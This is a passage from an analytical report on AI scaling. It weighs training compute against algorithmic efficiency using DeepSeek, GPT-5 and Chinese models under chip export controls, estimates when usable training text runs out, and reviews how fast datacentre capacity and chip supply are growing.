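Only Ho's guess tries to cover all of post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. His 80% range is twofold to 50-fold a year, and he treats even that range as rough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. Estimates this uncertain can't settle whether compute or methods contributed more in recent years, so evidence from individual models matters.

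### DeepSeek's cheap models

In early 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became the standard counterexample to the view that progress comes mainly from compute. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, nearly matched GPT-4o, which was seven months older. V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5 on a composite of tests in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at only $5.6 million. In January 2025 its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1.

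DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for V3 covers only the final training run. DeepSeek multiplied 2.79 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in its technical report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. The total also excludes salaries, and it counts rent for the chips instead of their purchase price. In 2025 DeepSeek added that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, calculated in much the same way.

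The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 covers only its final training run, so it isn't comparable with the whole budget of an American company. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. DeepSeek's run was still cheap compared with another company's final run, since Grok 4's took 246 million chip-hours, 88 times as many as V3's.

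The table compares several models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the scores are uncertain by several points.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3×10^25 | 142 |
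| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0×10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. These comparisons are evidence against the idea that training compute alone determines capability. They are a poor guide to the rate of progress, though, because some models use compute inefficiently. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and beat it with much less compute. Ho calculates that if this were a trend, efficiency would be rising about 240-million-fold a year.

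DeepSeek's methods may not have been exceptional either. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it gets 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers do, while Microsoft, which has specialised in small models, gets 60 times as much. V3 fits the general trend fairly well. If efficiency improves several-fold a year, some developer will always be able to match last year's best model cheaply.

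### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the models of 2026

GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with the view that compute drives progress, because OpenAI had plenty of chips but used fewer of them for the final training run. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released only six months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing the old pattern would have taken 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. Some people interpreted GPT-5's smaller training run as the end of scaling.

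Pretraining still worked, however. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so their methods were fairly similar. GPT-4.5, trained with ten times GPT-4's compute, performed at least as well as the trend predicted, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

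Epoch AI explains the saving with illustrative figures. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, for example $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. New reinforcement learning techniques then allowed a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training to perform as well overall. Applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and training tasks than OpenAI, which was behind Anthropic in coding, had time for.

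Capability rose a lot between GPT-4 and GPT-5, by 24 points on Epoch AI's index, while training compute only tripled. If methods improved threefold a year over those 29 months, their contribution was equivalent to a 14-fold increase in compute, and compute itself accounted for only about 30% of the growth. Mertens and colleagues got such a different answer largely because the last frontier model they studied was GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI relied on sheer size. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute.

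Defenders of the compute view can reasonably reply that training compute figures cover only the final run. OpenAI's spending on all research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The experiments that produced GPT-5's efficient training methods used a lot of compute themselves. If OpenAI also used a larger model to write training material for GPT-5, part of that model's compute should be counted too.

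The saving was also partly a one-off. By one estimate Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it within eight months, and further growth at the same rate would require a larger total training budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

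Outsiders can't yet check that prediction. Epoch AI's data from mid-2026 include a compute estimate for Kimi K2.5 but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in September it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. The two buildings operating at Abilene when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 could have supplied 8.7×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is a loose upper limit on the model's training compute if OpenAI trained it only there and for no more than 100 days. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, 16 points more than GPT-5 scored thirteen months earlier. Progress was slower between GPT-4 and GPT-5. More compute may explain much of the recent gain, but only the developers know how much they used.

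### Chinese developers as a natural experiment

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. If compute limits capability, Chinese developers should have fallen well behind. The biggest sites differ greatly in computing capacity. A Huawei datacentre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

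Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14, according to Epoch AI's index. Many of them are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models from any country have lagged the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, and the change is too small to show that the shortage of chips has begun to have an effect. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models already had. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177.

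Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth of GPT-5's training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, as in the earlier example, a developer with the leaders' methods but a tenth of their compute would be roughly ten months behind (log 10 / log 15 of a year). With Ho's higher guess for efficiency, the lag would be seven months. A lag of three or four months is shorter than either estimate, which could be because Chinese developers are more efficient, get help from elsewhere, or have models that look better on benchmarks than they are.

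Public benchmarks probably account for part of open models' apparent closeness to the best closed models. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. The longer lag is about what a tenfold difference in compute would produce by itself. In cybersecurity, the British government's AI institute put the best open models four to seven months behind, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The ranking of models can also depend on the index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53.

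Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, thinks closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. But in *My bets on open models mid 2026*, he finds it surprising that the gap has not grown, given how much more compute the closed developers have. The benchmarks' bias towards open models could hide a growing gap only if that bias kept increasing, which gives some support to his view that the gap has not grown.

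Chinese developers say they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to using less training compute, and said it planned to use more. The report is better evidence than the interview, because Liang would benefit if the embargo ended and because the report describes a specific weakness that more pretraining should help with.

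The export controls also restricted Chinese companies' access to compute less than an embargo would have. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. H800s are as fast as H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, though the links between chips are slower. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian datacentres. The total they rent is not public, so the difference in compute between Chinese and American companies could be smaller than the difference between the two countries' datacentres.

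Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, could be the most important confounder. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capability and took 3% of the compute to train. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes, and Lambert has argued that it doesn't explain all of the catching up.

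A developer that learns from a leader's outputs can stay a few months behind with much less compute, but it needs a leader to learn from. According to Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. The short lag is therefore good evidence that a developer can follow closely with a tenth of the compute, but much weaker evidence that it could have reached the frontier first with that amount.

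## Whether training data is running out

The supply of good public text is finite. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by only about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If training runs keep growing at the recent pace, the largest will need all the usable text by about the end of 2027, or sooner if developers keep their models small. Developers can postpone that date or train on something other than existing text. Both approaches work well for mathematics and programming, but much less well for work that nobody has written down.

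### How much usable text there is

The standard estimate comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that about half of any good training set had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated text, and that models could benefit from training on the same text several times. In a revision under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised the estimate to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

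They reached it in four steps:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages.
2. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these figures gives about 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, gives a median of 510 trillion.
3. Between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to train on.
4. Going through the text several times makes it worth two to five times as much.

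Filtering 510 trillion tokens for quality leaves 20%, or about 100 trillion distinct tokens. Multiplying by three to account for repetition gives the 300 trillion that Depue cites, so the amount of distinct text is probably closer to 100 trillion tokens.

Each step in the web estimate is rough. Google's index, for example, could hold anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. As a check, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much internet users write. They put it at 180–500 trillion tokens in 2024 and 3,100 trillion over the internet's history, including private messages and closed platforms. The web estimate is therefore at least plausible.

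### When a single training run would need all of it

If a developer trains on D tokens at k tokens per parameter, the model has D/k parameters. Putting this into the 6ND rule gives

training compute = 6 × D² / k

A model trained on 300 trillion tokens at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would have 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7×10^28 FLOP to train. That is 54 times the estimate for Grok 4, which came out in mid-2025. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, it will reach that level in about two and a half years, around the start of 2028. Villalobos and colleagues gave 2028 as their median date, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Their compute figure is higher, at 5×10^28 FLOP, because they expected the stock to have grown to about 400 trillion tokens by then.

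Overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than the standard ratio recommends, brings the date forward.

| Tokens per parameter | Example | Compute of a run that uses 300 trillion tokens | Date if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | the 2022 ratio | 2.7×10^28 FLOP | turn of 2027–28 |
| 39 | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4×10^28 FLOP | mid-2027 |
| 100 | overtraining by a factor of five | 5.4×10^27 FLOP | turn of 2026–27 |
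| 670 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, counting active parameters | 8×10^26 FLOP | autumn 2025 |

The last row shows the effect of using a mixture of experts. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion at a time, so training took only about 10^25 FLOP, which is low for so much text. A developer with Grok 4's compute, about fifty times as much, would already be close to the limit on available text if it kept the same ratio of tokens to active parameters. But it could use the extra compute for more active parameters instead of more text.

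What has happened since 2024 fits the forecast only in part. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest datasets to grow 2.4-fold a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion a year later, according to Tramel, in *synthetic pretraining tracker*. That was on trend, and the trend implied about 90 trillion by mid-2026. DeepSeek's 33 trillion falls well short. Other developers used less still: about 20 trillion for Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), going by its published training schedule, and 12.5 trillion for *Motif 3* (2026). (These counts are only loosely comparable. Motif's 12.5 trillion would be more than 15 trillion with other common ways of splitting text into tokens.)

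These runs used at most about a third of the distinct text that Epoch AI thinks is usable. They don't show whether training data is running out, because most of these developers have much less compute than the leading American developers, which don't publish the size of their datasets. The projected date for running out also assumes that compute grows fivefold a year. In September 2026 Grok 4 was still the largest run Epoch AI knew of, and every year without a larger one would delay that date by a year.

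### Training on the same text again

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens depends on repetition, and the evidence for repetition came mainly from one study. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave one model with 8.7 billion parameters 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size 44 billion tokens four times over. The second model's error was only 0.5% higher. They summed up the results in a formula for how much fresh text repeated text is worth:

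D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Under one fitted formula, training on repeated text is equivalent to training once on U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)) tokens of fresh text, where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are then equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes to one pass over about 10.5 times as much. With unlimited repetition, the equivalent amount approaches a limit of about 16 times the original text.

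Later experiments support the 2023 formula for the first few passes over the data, but not for later ones. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of several sizes on both fresh and repeated text to measure the value of a repeated token directly. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The 2023 formula predicts that the average repeated token will keep at least half the value of a fresh one for about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong found that it fell to half after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

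One reason for the difference is that too many passes make a model worse. It begins to memorise the particular text instead of learning patterns that also hold elsewhere, which is called overfitting. The 2023 formula can't represent this, and Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team removed most of the runs that overfitted before fitting it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count all the repeated tokens as fresh but add a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is

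P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. The penalty grows with each repeat, and it is worse for large models and small amounts of text.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this by using each formula to choose a model, then training it. All three models had a budget of 500 million distinct tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP. The original 2022 formula gave a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, which reached a perplexity (a measure of error on new text) of 20.4. Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, with a perplexity of 19.3, and the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, with a perplexity of 17.7. This is a good test because it used each formula to choose a model in advance instead of to fit existing results.

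The order in which a developer repeats text also matters. Chai and Xiong got much worse results when they replayed one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next, even though the model saw every token equally often. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of repeats varied strongly between subjects, and that for mathematics it rose with model size when the training text grew in proportion.

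The value of repetition to a model with trillions of parameters is much less clear. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that the ceiling on this value falls as models grow. If their formula held for a model of 2 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition would be worth only about 15% more text. But their largest model had 600 million parameters, so this extrapolates by a factor of more than 3,000. Chai and Xiong also found that repeats become more valuable as the number of tokens per parameter rises. They think Qin and colleagues got the opposite result by inferring the value from a fitted formula, since small errors in the fit can change that value a great deal.

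Without repetition, 100 trillion tokens would support an efficient run of 3×10^27 FLOP, which the fivefold trend would have reached in the summer of 2026. The hundred-day run on the New Carlisle site would need 89 trillion tokens, close to this limit. If a second pass through the data is nearly as good as the first, the limit rises to 1.2×10^28 FLOP and the date moves to mid-2027. That seems a reasonable assumption even for very large models, but the full threefold value from repetition in the Epoch AI estimate is less certain.

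### Getting more from the same text with more compute

A developer that has run out of text can still build a bigger model. By the corrected 2024 scaling formula, a model of 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens would have a reducible error of about 0.023. Training a model ten times as large on the same text would take ten times the compute and cut that error to 70% of its original value. With unlimited text, the same compute would cut it to 66%, so the shortage makes little difference to training at first. It matters more once the model is in use, because the larger model is ten times as expensive to run. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would cut the error to 46%, about what 80 times the original compute would achieve with unlimited text. Villalobos and colleagues similarly estimate that enlarging models without adding data could bring gains equivalent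 to up to a hundredfold increase in compute, followed by a plateau.

This calculation is probably optimistic. It assumes that too little text harms models of every size equally, but *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm grows as models get larger. It also assumes that all 300 trillion tokens are fresh.

Kim and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which text is fixed and compute is unlimited, using only 200 million tokens of web text. With normal settings, using larger models and repeating the text more times eventually made the results worse. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best value was 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better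 than training a single large model.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Error | Equivalent amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal settings, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, extrapolated to an infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.3× |
| Averaging too, extrapolated to infinitely many such models | 3.17 | 5.2× |

Using five models together, each with 1.4 billion parameters, gave the same benefit as training on 3.75 times as much text. A single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's benefit.

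Training the five models took about 1.3×10^20 FLOP if each went through the text 16 times, as the team's rule of thumb for groups suggests. That is about 11,000 times the 1.2×10^16 FLOP needed for an efficient single pass over 200 million tokens. Doing the same with 100 trillion tokens would take 3.4×10^31 FLOP, a thousand times as much as a hundred-day run on half a trillion dollars' worth of hardware at New Carlisle's price. Frontier developers therefore don't yet have enough compute to gain the equivalent of four times as much text by this method.

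Combining several models is more useful where text is scarce and the models are small. Kim and colleagues gave an existing model with 3 billion parameters further training on mathematical text. Using 4 billion tokens of that text, better settings and repeated passes raised a single model's average score on three mathematics tests from 30.6% to 35.8%. Eight such models together, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6%. One model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings scored 39.2%.

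Some of the other methods need much less compute. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%. Xu and colleagues hid random words in the training text and had the model predict the next word both with and without the gaps, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden words throughout a passage, had seemed better in an earlier result mostly because the ordinary model was trained with poor settings. On 100 million tokens with normal weight decay, a diffusion model had an error of 3.60 and an ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the errors were 3.48 and 3.42.

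### Text written by models

Models can write as much text as anyone wants. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024. That is 36.5 trillion a year, more than the 30 trillion words that an efficient training run on Grok 4's budget would use. The difficulty with training on this text is that it comes from what the models have already learned.

Villalobos and colleagues cite work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showing that when each generation of models trains on the output of the last, the text becomes steadily more uniform and less realistic. This effect is called model collapse, and chance alone is enough to start it. An expression that occurs once in a million sentences has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million sentences. A model trained only on a sample without it can't learn the expression or pass it on, so rare words, facts and styles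 disappear first.

The harm from training on generated text depends on that text replacing human text. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of the new text and the original 200 million tokens. The second model did considerably better than the first. The generated text added no new facts, so the gain came from using the same information better, much as it does when several models are averaged.

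Developers also use models to rewrite existing documents in other forms, such as questions and answers. Qin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made training 5 to 10 times faster. But in their own experiments, rewriting did better than repeating the original text only for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters. It did worse above about 190 million, and they extrapolated that it would stop helping at 7 billion. Their rewriting model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a large model probably learns little from a small model's paraphrases, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a stronger rewriter could do.

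Developers now deliberately train on generated text, while trying to keep unwanted generated text out of their web data. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data because of the risk of model collapse. Filtered and synthetic web pages together made up 49% of the text in the first phase of pretraining for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The developer of A.X K2, a model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, used stronger open models to generate new material, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

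A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so it needs a way to tell its own models' good output from bad. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do this. If a model writes a hundred proofs and a proof checker accepts three, those three are reliable new training material, even though the model could not have picked them out itself. Villalobos and colleagues mention AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated examples. They were less sure the method would work for ordinary language, which has no equivalent of a proof checker.

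### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the images on the web are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and all the video to 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. Adding these to the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text would make the total about four times as large. Efficient training compute grows with the square of the data, so the larger total would support 18 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is less than two years of growth, and only if a second of video teaches a model as much as 30 tokens of text. According to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images together, but it did so to give the model vision, so the example doesn't show that images can replace text.

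Closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens of private text. Using all of it would delay running out of data by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers could do so, because it would seriously violate users' privacy, much of the text is low quality, and rival companies own it.

Developers can buy smaller collections of data, which add few tokens but may cover subjects that the web doesn't. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) described OpenAI and Google as racing to secure data, and Anthropic has scanned books.

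In principle, developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or about 93 trillion tokens. That is nearly as much as all the distinct usable text on the web. They put the wages at hundreds of billions of dollars and dismissed the idea as uneconomical. The four largest datacentre companies now spend more than that in a year, so they could afford it, but people typing without pause all day would write very little that is useful for training.

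### From text to tasks

Reinforcement learning shifts the shortage from text to tasks with checkable answers. For programming work, developers build environments, which are simulated workplaces with files, software and a test of whether the model has done the job.

Tasks wear out in a different way from text. The method DeepSeek uses to train V4 has the model attempt a task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If they all succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

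1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

At a success rate of 50%, a set of eight attempts includes both successes and failures 99% of the time. At 99% or 1%, only 8% of sets include both, so nearly all the compute is wasted. A better model therefore needs harder tasks that it can still sometimes solve. Depue says developers have used the mathematics and programming problems that were already online and are quickly running out of hard tasks.

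Developers can generate some tasks automatically. Moonshot built a large system to synthesise examples of agentic work for Kimi K2, and trained the model in both real and artificial environments, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Programming suits this approach particularly well because a developer can remove a feature from working software, ask the model to restore it, and check the result with the program's existing tests.

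DeepSeek has also tried to extend reinforcement learning to work that no program can check. People write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and the model grades its own attempts against it. DeepSeek trains the model to grade as well as to answer, and says this takes only a few human judgements. Training on such tasks then needs much less human labour, but it depends on how well the model grades. A model that can't distinguish a good insurance settlement from a bad one can't improve by grading its own settlements, unless the people who wrote the rubric included that knowledge.

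### What developers spend on data

Depue estimates that AI developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and he expects total data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. A growing share of the money goes to specialists who write difficult tasks, record how they do their work or build environments, and less goes to unskilled labelling. Mercor, a three-year-old company that hires such experts for AI developers, is rumoured to have $2 billion in revenue. Depue gives no source for the $7 billion figure, which excludes what developers spend on their own data teams, so it is only a rough guide.

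Seven billion dollars is about 1% of the capital expenditure that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026, so even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be small beside the spending on compute. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues pointed out that leading developers spent far more on compute than on data, and said they would expect this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It clearly hasn't reversed, which is decent evidence that developers still get more from an extra dollar of compute than from an extra dollar of data. Spending is an imperfect measure, though, because most web text is free to collect and some of the most valuable records aren't for sale.

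Depue thinks spending on data already explains some differences between companies. He attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity largely to carefully chosen text and specially built tasks. He offers no measurements, but the explanation is plausible because the companies buy similar chips and train on much the same web text.

### Where compute can replace data

Compute replaces data best when a computer can check the work. A developer can then use compute to generate training material almost without limit, as long as someone keeps supplying suitable tasks. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 suggest that the shortage of text did little to hold models back in mathematics. Programming is similar, although it is easier to test whether software works than whether it is what the customer wanted.

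For general knowledge and ordinary writing, extra compute substitutes for new text much less effectively. Training on the same text a second time is almost as useful as training on new text, and better training settings add a little more. Beyond that, the experiments needed many times more compute to match the benefit of a few times more text, and all the 2026 experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier. Larger models can extend the gains from pretraining for a while after new text runs out, so progress should slow gradually rather than stop on a particular date.

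Compute can't replace observations that nobody has made or recorded. For example, a model can't learn from simulation how a new drug affects the liver unless someone already understands the liver well enough to write the simulation. Otherwise, someone has to run the experiment. Someone also has to record unwritten know-how, unless models can pick it up on the job, as Amodei expects. Building more datacentres doesn't make either task much faster.

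## What holds up new datacentre capacity

The world's supply of AI computing is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the companies that buy it still want more than they can get. In 2024 and 2025 they complained mostly about electricity. In 2026 the worst shortage has been of chips, especially the memory inside them, though lack of power still delays individual sites. Fixing these shortages takes years because it requires new factories, power stations or transmission lines.

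### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that, of the 20 million H100-equivalents chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's AI sales in dollars more than quadrupled in 2023, when the boom began, and have since grown about 70% a year.

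The total stock of chips and the yearly additions grow at different rates. In 2025 the stock tripled, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. We can use these figures to calculate the additions in each year, then extend the series by assuming that additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | Added (million H100-equivalents) | Total at the end of the year | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
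| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026, projected | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027, projected | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |

The total grew very fast at first because it started so small, but its growth rate falls over time towards that of the additions. The 2.6-fold growth Epoch AI measured over the past year is close to the projection. The total would still have grown by two thirds if chipmakers had sold only as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, so a rising total is weak evidence that production is still expanding.

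The biggest sites have grown faster than total capacity. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 1 in Tennessee had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 in May 2026. The record for power at one site has grown only 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Better chips explain the difference, since the leading ones perform about 40% more calculations per watt each year.

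Growth at the largest sites may soon slow a little. If the seven-month trend continued, the largest site would have about 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expected by then, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, and only if Meta finishes it on time.

### The 2024 forecast for 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 if someone was willing to pay for it. It projected the supply of power, chips and data separately, mostly from the published plans of utilities and manufacturers. It assumed that one developer could get 10–40% of the available power or chips and would train for two to nine months.

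| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power at several linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | does not apply | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

The study concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible. It forecast that power would run short first, then chips.

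Latency is the unavoidable delay in each step of training, because the calculation for a batch of text has to pass through the model's layers in order before training can adjust the parameters. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, but beyond a certain size, larger batches help less and less. A training run therefore needs a minimum number of steps, each of which takes a minimum time.

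Linking distant sites adds delay, but not enough to matter. Signals take about 0.11 seconds to make two trips around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, which leaves time for 240 million steps in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, that would allow a run of 6×10^31 FLOP. The volume of data that sites must exchange limits training at a smaller scale. One network switch of the time would take about five seconds per step for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would cap the run at 3×10^28 FLOP. Operators can raise that cap fairly cheaply by installing more switches and fibre.

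To estimate the power needed, the researchers started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 drew about 1,700 watts, including its cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. But they expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Meta's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

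They expected American datacentre capacity to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90, with non-AI computing using 60. That would leave 30 gigawatts for AI, of which the largest developer might use 8 for a single training run.

This forecast for power was much too low. AI datacentres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing, so it probably had more than 20 gigawatts. The study had expected it to have 30 five years later, though the counts may not cover quite the same buildings. The researchers had called their assumption conservative because it had power supply growing no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting.

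The chip forecast was also too low, at least for the early years. The study cited plans to expand TSMC's advanced packaging, a late step in making AI chips, by 60% a year through 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a month at the end of 2025, an increase of nearly 90%.

Developers have been slower to use this capacity for giant training runs. The study assumed that the largest run would grow fourfold a year. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's, the largest known. To reach that size by the end of 2030, developers starting from a run as large as Grok 4's would have to enlarge their runs about 4.5-fold a year for four years. They would also need almost 20 million H100-equivalents for one run, as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025.

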